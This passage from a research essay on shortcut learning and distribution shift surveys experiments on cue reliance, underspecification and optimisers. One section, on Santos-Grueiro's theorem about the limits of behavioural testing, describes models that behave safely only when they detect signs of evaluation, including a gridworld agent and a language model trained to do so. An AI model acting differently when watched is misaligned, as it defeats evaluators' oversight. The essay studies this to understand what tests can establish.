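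I take this as good evidence that CLIP succeeded with drawings largely because it had seen drawings. It is weaker evidence that CLIP relies on shortcuts, because a model with the right rule can also fail on drawings, as in the earlier sketch example. Some learning did carry over from photographs, since models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The photograph-only models also kept CLIP's effective robustness on natural photographs. But the 57 million photographs presumably include plenty of odd angles and cluttered rooms, so that robustness may also come from having seen similar images. Testing this would take another round of filtering for each kind of photograph.

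CLIP does worse on kinds of images that are rare on the web. It reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where a basic classifier working on raw pixels does better. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. They call it "a naive assumption" that varied training data will make all future data effectively familiar. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise reports no robustness advantage for CLIP over standard models on ImageNet-C, a set of digitally corrupted images. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites benchmarks from 2023 to 2026 as evidence that image corruptions and similar changes can still make newer vision-language models perform worse.

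Broad training data reduce failures, and a developer may not care why. If a model will only meet conditions that its training covered, broad data are a good solution. But the model's success in those conditions isn't evidence that it will succeed in conditions the training missed.

### Learned but not used

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that even models that fail when conditions change have often learned the intended features but give them too little weight.

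Most image classifiers have two parts. Many layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the features, and a last layer adds these up with weights $w$ to produce a score:

$$s(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b.$$

Kirichenko and colleagues train the whole network in the usual way on the biased data. They then freeze $\phi$, discard the last layer, and fit a new one to a small set of held-out examples in which all groups are equally common, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. They fit this layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, then repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

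On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. They also tested three other datasets. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the cue. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are the cue. In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of a social group.

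| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by how common it was in training, so they fall when the model stops using a cue that usually worked. The worst-group results are close to those of Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set.

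The new last layer can only reweight what the earlier layers supply, so those layers must have contained usable information about the birds. A simpler test supports this. A network trained on data in which the background always matched the bird scored 38.4% on its worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, without retraining the network, its worst-group accuracy was 94%. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the same grey images.

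Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a Waterbirds image is roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. When the two scores favour different answers, the larger one determines the result. So the network can classify a bird correctly on a grey background and still misclassify the same bird in front of a lake, because the lake's score is larger. The experiments with coloured squares described earlier had similar results.

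The networks in the Waterbirds experiment had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Their bird features may have come from there rather than from the biased data, in which case the result is more evidence for broad training. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with networks trained from scratch. Each image had an easy digit, 0 or 1, in its top half and a harder image in its bottom half, which determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but it was less accurate when that half showed a car or a truck. When the digit matched in 99% or 95% of training images, a new last layer could recover the bottom half for digits, clothing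 and vehicles alike.

Real networks seem to learn more alongside the cue than the toy model in the earlier argument about gradient starvation suggests, although they can still learn little beyond the cue when it is perfect and the other feature is hard enough to learn.

Retraining only the last layer did less to shift networks from texture to shape. Fitting a new last layer to the repainted ImageNet images raised the share of shape answers on conflict images from 21.4% to 34.0%, well below the 81% from training the whole network on them. The network trained on both repainted and ordinary images, then briefly on ordinary ImageNet alone, chose shape only 20.5% of the time, so training on the repainted images didn't leave it with a preference for shape when texture disagreed.

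Features that a model has learned but doesn't use are reassuring to a developer who knows the cue and can collect balanced examples, because retraining the last layer on those examples is quick and takes little compute. They offer very little comfort to a user of the original model, which still misclassifies birds on the wrong background, whatever a second classifier could extract from its features. The repair also supplies what was missing from training, namely examples in which the cue fails. It isn't always complete, either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

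### Tasks made to be unfamiliar

It is hard to know what counts as a shift for a language model, since its training data may contain nearly anything. One response is to invent tasks that nobody is likely to have written down. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described the rules of fictional languages to language models and asked them to write in those languages, without showing any examples of correct output. They dispute the claim that such models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. Following familiar patterns usually produces the wrong output in these tasks, so the tasks work somewhat like conflict tests.

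They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They ran Qwen3 both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps. Llama was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule, and most rules came in three wordings so that the results wouldn't depend on a single phrasing.

The first group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition, the model wrote an ordinary story. In another, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models only repeat what is in the prompt, the last two conditions should give similar results. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was 0% in the ordinary story, 0.2% when the prompt only listed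 the pairs, and 56.6% when the prompt asked for a story in the new language. Qwen in thinking mode and OLMo showed the same pattern, at 62.9% and 70.7% in the last condition. Llama's results did not differ significantly between the last two conditions.

A second group asked models to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb. When told that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs, even though neighbouring verbs in ordinary text are usually related.

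The translation tasks were the hardest. In the first, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in one fictional language and the future tense in the other, and the other endings rotate in the same way. Copying the endings gives the wrong tenses, so a model has to work out what each ending means. The task had about 15 such constraints. Every model's answers were closer to the correct one than random strings were, and some models produced exact matches. The second translation task had about 17 constraints, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is best, Qwen in thinking mode had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0.

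Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether the models could have seen the answers in training. They searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But the developers of GPT-4o and Qwen, the two strongest models, haven't published their full training data, so the search can't rule out that those models saw the answers.

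The results seem hard to explain by surface patterns alone. The rotated endings are the most convincing case because copying produces a specific wrong answer. Beating random strings is weak evidence, at least in the first translation task, where a model could gain some similarity by reusing pieces of the prompt. The steep drop on the second task suggests that familiar forms still matter a great deal. Merely listing the rare letter pairs also had a small but detectable effect on every model, so irrelevant features of the prompt still affected the models even when they followed the instruction. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models sometimes form abstractions from meaning, not that they reason or usually follow the intended rule.

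They suspect that many benchmarks don't measure the abilities they are supposed to. Llama 3 scores 79.5% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, but showed no measurable success on the second translation task. They don't recommend their own tasks as a new benchmark either.

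## The case that training and testing leave the answer open

Unlike the first two views, the third holds that training often doesn't lead to a predictable kind of rule, because several rules can score equally well and accidents of training determine which one the model learns. The question "cue or purpose?" also has no answer until someone specifies how conditions change, because two rules differ only if they give different answers on some input.

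*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) separates this problem from the one in the 95-and-90 example, where the shortcut was more accurate than the intended rule on the training data. The paper calls cases like that structural. One of its examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, in which case a model had to use the ink to be as accurate as possible, and training it again would produce the same defect. When a task is underspecified, the intended features are good enough, but other rules score just as well, so two training runs that differ in some trivial detail can produce models that fail in different ways.

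They illustrate this with an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on a disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\Big(\beta-\frac1D\Big)I,$$

so early case counts reveal only the difference $\beta-1/D$. That difference is 0.1 per day if $D=1$ and $\beta=1.1$, and also if $D=20$ and $\beta=0.15$. In the first case, at most about 0.4% of the population is infected at once. In the second, the peak is 30%. A fitting procedure may return either answer, depending on the value of $D$ from which it starts.

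### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained a network many times, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They checked that the resulting networks scored similarly on test data from the same distribution as the training data, then compared them under other conditions.

For their vision case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, on ImageNet. They tested both sets on ObjectNet and on photographs with strong digital corruptions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, in percentage points.

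| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Within two standard deviations of the average, the copies' accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 76.1% on ordinary photographs, but from about 15% to 25% on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. More training data didn't remove the effect, since the accuracy of BiT's copies also varied much more on some types of corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

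The spread among the copies is real, but the drop they all share is far larger. Every ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated photographs, which suggests a common weakness, such as a lack of pixelated training images, more than an arbitrary choice among rules. Retraining with new seeds finds only some of the rules that fit the data, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, so the spread may understate how much the data leave open.

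Their medical case is a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies on images from the United States and India, varying only the random starting point of the final stage of training. They then tested the copies on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training, measuring AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test of 3,712 images. Smaller test sets produce more variation by chance, but the difference remained statistically significant after accounting for this (one-sided p = 0.007).

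They also compared the risk estimates of two copies with how often patients actually had the disease. The copies were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A hospital using the standard test to choose between them would have had no reason to prefer either, but the choice would matter once it bought a new camera.

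Neither case shows whether any copy relied on a cue, because blurred photographs and new cameras don't set a cue against the intended rule. The language experiments come closer to showing this. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT from scratch, then trained each one 20 times on sentence pairs from MultiNLI, producing 100 models. All scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. Their scores varied much more on HANS, the conflict test in which shared words point to the wrong answer, and were barely correlated with standard accuracy (rank correlation 0.07).

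They found similar variation on a task where models decide which person a pronoun refers to. The grammar of the test sentences determines the answer, but a model can also guess from gender stereotypes about jobs. All 100 models trained for this task scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. To measure reliance on stereotypes, they correlated each model's gender associations for various jobs with the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a similarly wide range, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, and that claims about an architecture or training method require testing models trained from several random seeds.

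This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding that in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift, because their models differed widely in accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models within about a point of each other. In-distribution accuracy can be good evidence that an 80% model will beat a 60% model on new photographs and still be useless for choosing between two models at 76%.

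### A theorem about what tests can identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the third view a formal version for language models. His question is whether good behaviour in tests can establish that a model follows the intended norms everywhere. Let $\theta$ be a hypothesis about the rule a model follows, and let $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$ be the probability that a model following it takes action $a$ after the interaction $h$, given some sign $z$ that it is being tested. The theorem has three premises:

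1. The tests cover finitely many situations.
2. The possible rules include some that depend on $z$, so a model can behave differently when it sees signs of a test.
3. At least two hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, agree in every tested situation but differ in some situation beyond the tests.

The conclusion is that no result of these tests can show which of the two hypotheses is true. For a test $E$ in which the evaluator sends messages $o_1, o_2, \dots$ and the model replies with $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the probability of a given transcript with $t$ exchanges, for a fixed sign $z$, is

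$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} q_i\,r_i(\theta,z).$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the evaluator sends message $o_i$ at that point, and $r_i(\theta,z)$ is the probability under $\pi_\theta$ that the model replies with $a_i$. Averaging over the signs present in the test gives the transcript's overall probability. Only the factors $r_i$ depend on the hypothesis, and the third premise makes them equal for $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses.

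The argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which nearly states the conclusion. That premise can be true because the number of tests is finite. The proof would hold without the second premise, because two rules could also agree on everything tested and differ on some ordinary question that nobody asked. The second premise matters in practice because, if a model responds to signs of testing, an evaluator can add thousands of new questions without learning how the model behaves when those signs are absent.

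Santos-Grueiro simulates this with agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, while in use they appear only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere. The other takes a safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

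He also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and behaviour in use can differ. Let $R$ record whether a situation is a test or real use, with both equally common, and let $Z$ be everything the model can observe. Then

$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $V$ is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions between the two settings, and $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the model's observations reveal about which setting it is in. If they reveal 0.005 nats of information, $V$ is at most 10 percentage points. If they reveal nothing, $V$ is zero. This gives evaluators something to work on, since they can try to make tests resemble real use. But it requires the questions themselves to be alike as well as the setting, and a 10-point limit still leaves room for rare and serious failures.

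Santos-Grueiro claims that passing behavioural tests leaves open every hypothesis that predicts the same results. He doesn't infer that a model which passes is deceptive, and he still regards the tests as indispensable for finding failures. The theorem holds only under its premises, and he writes that it is "not intended as a universal impossibility result".

### Does the argument prove too much?

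The same reasoning applies to people. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour, so a candidate who drives carefully only beside an examiner would pass. The reasoning applies to all induction, since any finite set of observations fits theories that predict different things about the next one. Santos-Grueiro compares his result to this old problem in the philosophy of science. If the argument showed that nobody can know how a model will behave in new conditions, it would also show that nobody can know whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

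The usual reply is that people bring prior knowledge to the evidence. Bayes' rule shows where it enters. For test results $D$,

$$\frac{P(\theta\mid D)}{P(\theta'\mid D)}=\frac{P(\theta)}{P(\theta')}\times\frac{P(D\mid\theta)}{P(D\mid\theta')}.$$

Under the theorem, the last fraction equals 1, so the tests leave the odds between these two hypotheses unchanged. They do rule out, or at least make less likely, the hypotheses that predicted different results. If an evaluator had good reason beforehand to think $\theta$ a thousand times likelier than $\theta'$, it is still a thousand times likelier after the tests. Epidemiologists get around their version of the problem in a similar way. According to D'Amour and colleagues, they use data on how infections progress in patients to narrow down $D$, and data on how often people meet to narrow down $\beta$.

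For trained models, the prior knowledge is about what training tends to produce. A rule such as "do the task, except when nobody is testing" is longer than "do the task", so the simplicity bias discussed earlier should make training less likely to produce it, unless something in training favours the extra condition. The condition could arise through reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on its prediction of what the grader rewards.

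Santos-Grueiro answers that inductive bias doesn't solve the problem in practice. He cites a language model that he trained with standard methods on about 1,500 examples to respond one way when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another way when told it was deployed. But the examples explicitly taught this difference, so the experiment shows that training can produce such a rule when developers intend it, and is weak evidence about what ordinary training produces.

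The seed experiments are a better reason to be cautious about relying on prior knowledge. The researchers knew the architecture, the data and the training procedure exactly, and still couldn't predict how strongly a given copy of BERT would rely on gender. They could have predicted a useful range, but a developer who releases a single model needs to know where in that range it falls. Prior knowledge is also weaker for a new kind of model than for a new driver, because examiners have long experience of how people drive after passing the test.

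### When a cue is worth using

Another difficulty is that a cue may be worth using, although the word suggests something a good model would ignore. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) study *adversarial examples*, images with tiny changes that people can't see but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these errors, which many researchers had treated as flukes, often arise because the classifier uses patterns that are useful for prediction but that people don't notice.

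For labels $y=\pm1$, they call a feature $f$ *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robust* if it still does after an opponent has made the worst allowed small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training gives a model no reason to avoid such features.

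To test whether they help, the researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of, say, a dog until an ordinary model classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They built whole training sets this way, so every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained new models on these sets and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Restricted ImageNet |
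|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog in training is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats and score about 0%. The classifiers in that row scored far higher, so they must have learned a good deal from the invisible patterns, and those patterns must correlate with the correct label in ordinary photographs.

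Being useful for prediction doesn't make these patterns part of what a cat is. The test photographs came from the same source as the originals, so the experiment can't show whether the patterns would survive a change of source. It does show that patterns meaningless to people can still help predict labels, and that training only for accuracy doesn't favor the features people think count. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim to explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which don't use predictive features and seem to be flaws specific to one set of trained weights.

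Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show with a small linear model that using a cue can be right under one shift and wrong under another. An outcome $Y$ has two causes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, but the model can observe only $C_2$. It can also observe $X$, which doesn't affect $Y$ but carries information about the hidden cause:

$$Y=C_1+C_2+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad X=C_1-C_2+\varepsilon_X.$$

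In medicine, $C_1$ might be a hidden state of the body and $X$ a laboratory reading that partly reflects it. The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

If the model uses only $C_2$, its best prediction is $C_2$ itself. The error is $C_1+\varepsilon_Y$, and the mean squared error is 2. If it also uses $X$, least squares gives the prediction $1.5\,C_2+0.5\,X$. Substituting for $X$ leaves the error

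$$0.5\,C_1+\varepsilon_Y-0.5\,\varepsilon_X,$$

with a mean squared error of 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5. The proxy removes half of the hidden cause from the error and adds half of its own noise. The table shows what happens if conditions change after training while the model stays the same.

| Change after training | Error using $C_2$ only | Error using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
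| Mean of $C_1$ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to $C_2$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to $X$ | 2 | 2.5 |

Extra noise in $C_2$ makes no difference because $C_2$ cancels out of both errors. A rise in the hidden cause makes the proxy more useful, since a model that ignores $X$ misses the whole rise. The proxy becomes harmful only when $X$ itself is disturbed by added noise with a variance above 2. In this example, the model that uses only a genuine cause is more robust to a faulty laboratory instrument but less robust to a change in the patients.

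Zuo and Wang propose looking at the new inputs before deciding whether to use $X$. In simulations that mixed all three kinds of shift, their method had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using $X$ and 3.38 for never using it. But looking at the inputs doesn't always help. Adding noise of variance 4 to the hidden cause changes the observed data in exactly the same way as adding it to $X$. In both cases, the variance of $X$ rises from 3 to 7 and its covariance with $C_2$ stays at −1. Yet using $X$ reduces the error from 6 to 2.5 when the noise is in the hidden cause, and raises it from 2 to 2.5 when the noise is in $X$. No rule based on the inputs alone can choose correctly in both cases, so someone has to know what changed or collect some correct answers under the new conditions.

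## What decides which feature a model uses

The three views differ on whether cue reliance can be predicted. If it depends on a few measurable factors, a developer could predict from the data and the training plan which cues a model will use. If it depends mostly on accidents of training, as the copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds might suggest, the developer could find out only by training the model and testing it. Several groups have tested this by varying one factor and holding the others fixed.

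### Ease

To test whether networks favour easy cues, researchers need cues that are equally reliable. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several cues each predict the label perfectly. They named the design WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people switch between card-sorting rules.

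In training, the cues always vary together. Every picture with label 1 might show a small white square, every picture with label 2 a medium red ellipse, and every picture with label 3 a large green triangle. The test then mixes the cues. If a network labels a small green ellipse 1, it is using size. If it answers 2, it is using shape, and if it answers 3, colour. All three answers are consistent with the training data, because each cue predicted the label equally well.

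Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network, a small convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each ten times from different starting weights. The pictures varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. All three networks relied mainly on colour. The feed-forward network and the transformer relied on it almost completely, while ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the predictive cues, the networks relied mainly on size. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, although by smaller margins. Those three cues together didn't account for the networks' perfect scores on faces like the training ones, so the networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled.

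The order of the cues hardly changed between runs or between types of network. This is compatible with the seed experiments, which found that how strongly a model relied on a cue varied from copy to copy. We may be able to predict which cue a model will rely on most even when we can't predict exactly how much.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by how much of parameter space each solution occupies. This space has one dimension per weight, so each point in it is one setting of the network's weights. Some settings fit the training set by colour and others by orientation. If the colour settings occupy a much larger region, training from a random start is more likely to end there.

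Nobody can measure such regions directly, so the researchers used two indirect tests on ResNet20. In the first, they trained networks to use one cue, shifted the networks' weights by a random amount, and retrained the networks on the ambiguous pictures. Networks that had used colour went back to colour even after large shifts, while the others moved towards colour as the shifts grew. In the second, they joined a colour solution to an orientation solution by a curve of weights that all fitted the ambiguous training set. Networks along the curve used colour except close to the orientation end.

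The colour region may be larger because colour is simpler. To estimate how complex each cue is, the researchers looked for the smallest version of the network that could learn it alone with under 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, since even the largest version they tried failed to learn it. They connect this to an earlier result about networks with randomly chosen weights, which says that the probability of getting a function $f$ is at most roughly

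$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each extra bit of description lowers the ceiling by the same factor.

This improves on the claim that networks learn the "easiest" solution because it measures ease separately from which cue a network ends up using, so the claim could have turned out false. But the match was shown for only four cues in one artificial dataset, and it isn't perfect. ResNet20 used size more than shape, even though shape solutions were more stable in the weight-shifting test. The formula also describes random weights, not trained ones.

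### Ease against reliability

Outside the laboratory, the easy cue is usually less reliable than the intended feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measured how much reliability a network loses by using easier features. They call reliability *predictivity* and ease *availability*.

Their data contain a cue $z_s$ and an intended feature $z_c$. Each is a noisy number, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The network sees

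$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a 100-dimensional input. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the cue larger without making it more informative, so the best possible classifier wouldn't change its answers. The researchers measured how much more a network relied on the cue than this best classifier did, and called the difference *shortcut bias*.

When both features were 90% reliable, networks favoured the larger one. They could also favour a less reliable cue if it was large enough. A cue with 85% reliability and 64 times the amplification produced a clear bias, which grew as the researchers added layers.

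Linear models showed almost no bias, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one. The two classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap, so one weighting is best, and a linear model can compensate for a larger input by giving it a smaller weight. The earlier toy model of gradient starvation was also linear, but it got nine tenths of its score from the stronger cue. Both of its features predicted the label perfectly, so many weightings fitted the data.

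For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they derived a condition for which feature has more influence. Using the function $\Phi^{-1}$ from the accuracy plots, it is the feature with the larger value of

$$\alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{predictivity}).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is 1.28 at 90% and 1.04 at 85%, so an 85% cue should overtake a 90% feature once the cue is about 1.24 times as large. The condition gives only the direction of the bias, and the derivation needs several approximations. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so it could be too small to notice near that ratio.

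The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues showed a ResNet-18 pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it too much, even if the square was more reliable. They then used photographs from Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background a more reliable predictor, the network's accuracy on photographs where the bird and background indicated different labels fell much faster than a statistically optimal classifier's would. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking away its colour each improved accuracy on those photographs. This fits the earlier example of grass as a cue for cows.

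Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in data that wasn't designed for it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a cue's availability rose when the cue became more strongly correlated with the label. The measure could also miss a cue that the network learned later than another, so a developer could get a low reading for a cue that the model will eventually use.

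### When the cue appears

Training conditions often change partway through, for example when a developer further trains a model on a narrow task after it has learned from broad data. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that first learns without a reliable cue will ignore the cue later.

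The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a faint texture laid over each photograph. In the first stage of training, the texture matched the object in 10% (chance) to 100% of cases, depending on the network. In the second stage, the texture was highly predictive of the object for every network. On conflict images, where the texture belonged to a different class from the object, a network could answer with the object's class, the texture's class or neither. The figures are averages over two types of convolutional network and three seeds.

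| Texture matched object in first stage | Chose object, before second stage | Chose texture, before second stage | Chose object, after one pass | Chose texture, after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Networks that first trained with a random texture mostly ignored it. A single pass through data in which texture was a reliable cue undid most of this effect, and after 48 passes every network chose the texture every time. Despite the paper's title, the cue's reliability in the latest training mattered more here than its earlier reliability. The networks that went back to texture after brief training on ordinary ImageNet fit this pattern.

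The benefit lasted longer on easier tasks. With handwritten digits, a small convolutional network whose first stage had a 25% match still classified 63.3% of conflict images correctly after one pass through the cue-rich data. A small attention-based network classified 95.4% correctly. The photograph networks recognised objects poorly even before the second stage, at 30.5%, so the rule they had learned was already weak. A strong model might keep its rule for longer, but these experiments don't test one.

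Park and colleagues also degraded the images while keeping the texture predictive, to test whether poor image quality alone would discourage shortcuts. It didn't, and these networks got none of the conflict photographs right even before the second stage. The network learns something else only when the texture stops predicting the label.

### The optimiser

The *optimiser* is the rule that turns each calculated error into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Adam, which is widely used, also divides each change by a running estimate of the size of recent ones, so weights with small effects can change about as fast as weights with large effects.

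The toy model shows why this might matter. Its weight on the cue grew three times as fast as its weight on the intended feature. If training used only the direction of each change, not its size, as Adam does on its first step, both weights would grow equally fast. The cue would then supply three quarters of the score instead of nine tenths. The model would be 76% confident in the right answer without the cue, instead of 61%, but it would still be wrong with the cue reversed.

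In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar partial improvement in real networks. They trained networks to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, with a red or green patch in the corner as the cue. After they swapped the patch colours, the network trained with Adam scored 86% and the one trained with SGD scored 66.6%. Adam also gave higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

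The gain was less useful on the earlier task of classifying a car or truck shown below a digit, here with the digit as a 95% reliable cue. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Refitting the last layer on balanced examples raised these to 71.0% and 84.7%, so both networks had learned a lot about vehicles but, before refitting, answered mostly by the digit. In WCST-ML, Scimeca and colleagues trained the feed-forward network with Adam and the transformer with SGD, and both networks relied on colour over the other cues.

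Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, compared SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts whole matrices of weights together. They trained networks with one hidden layer on two artificial tasks that included a cue. In the voting task, the label is the majority of 17 weak signals, and a single strong cue matches it about 90% of the time in training. In the pairs task, the label depends on whether two hidden signals agree, and the cue matches it about 65% of the time in training. At test time, the cue matches the label half the time in both tasks.

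| Accuracy | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, cue agrees with label | 98.2% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Voting, cue conflicts with label | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Pairs, cue agrees with label | 90.0% | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Pairs, cue conflicts with label | 81.7% | 72.3% | 83.4% |

Muon relied on the cue most in the voting task and least in the pairs task. Adam's advantage over SGD was small in the voting task and absent in the pairs task. Cue reliance therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed property of an optimiser.

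The difference between the tasks is much larger than the difference between optimisers, and reliability probably explains part of it. Networks trained on the voting task without the cue reached about 80% accuracy, so following a cue that was right 90% of the time gave better results in training, as with rule C in the earlier example. In the pairs task, the intended rule was usually more accurate than the cue. Zhang and Liu point out that the tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

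Irrelevant inputs also affected the results. On the rarest of the pairs task's three kinds of case, Muon scored 67.6%, compared with 55.6% for SGD and 56.0% for Adam. When Zhang and Liu retrained the networks with the weights attached to background noise fixed at their starting values, the scores rose to 84.4%, 84.9% and 88.6%, and Muon's lead disappeared. Each result averages only three seeds. Some of the selected learning rates were also at the edge of the range searched, so better tuning could change the rankings.

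### Training against the cue

If the ordinary objective rewards reliance on cues, a different objective might remove it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error:

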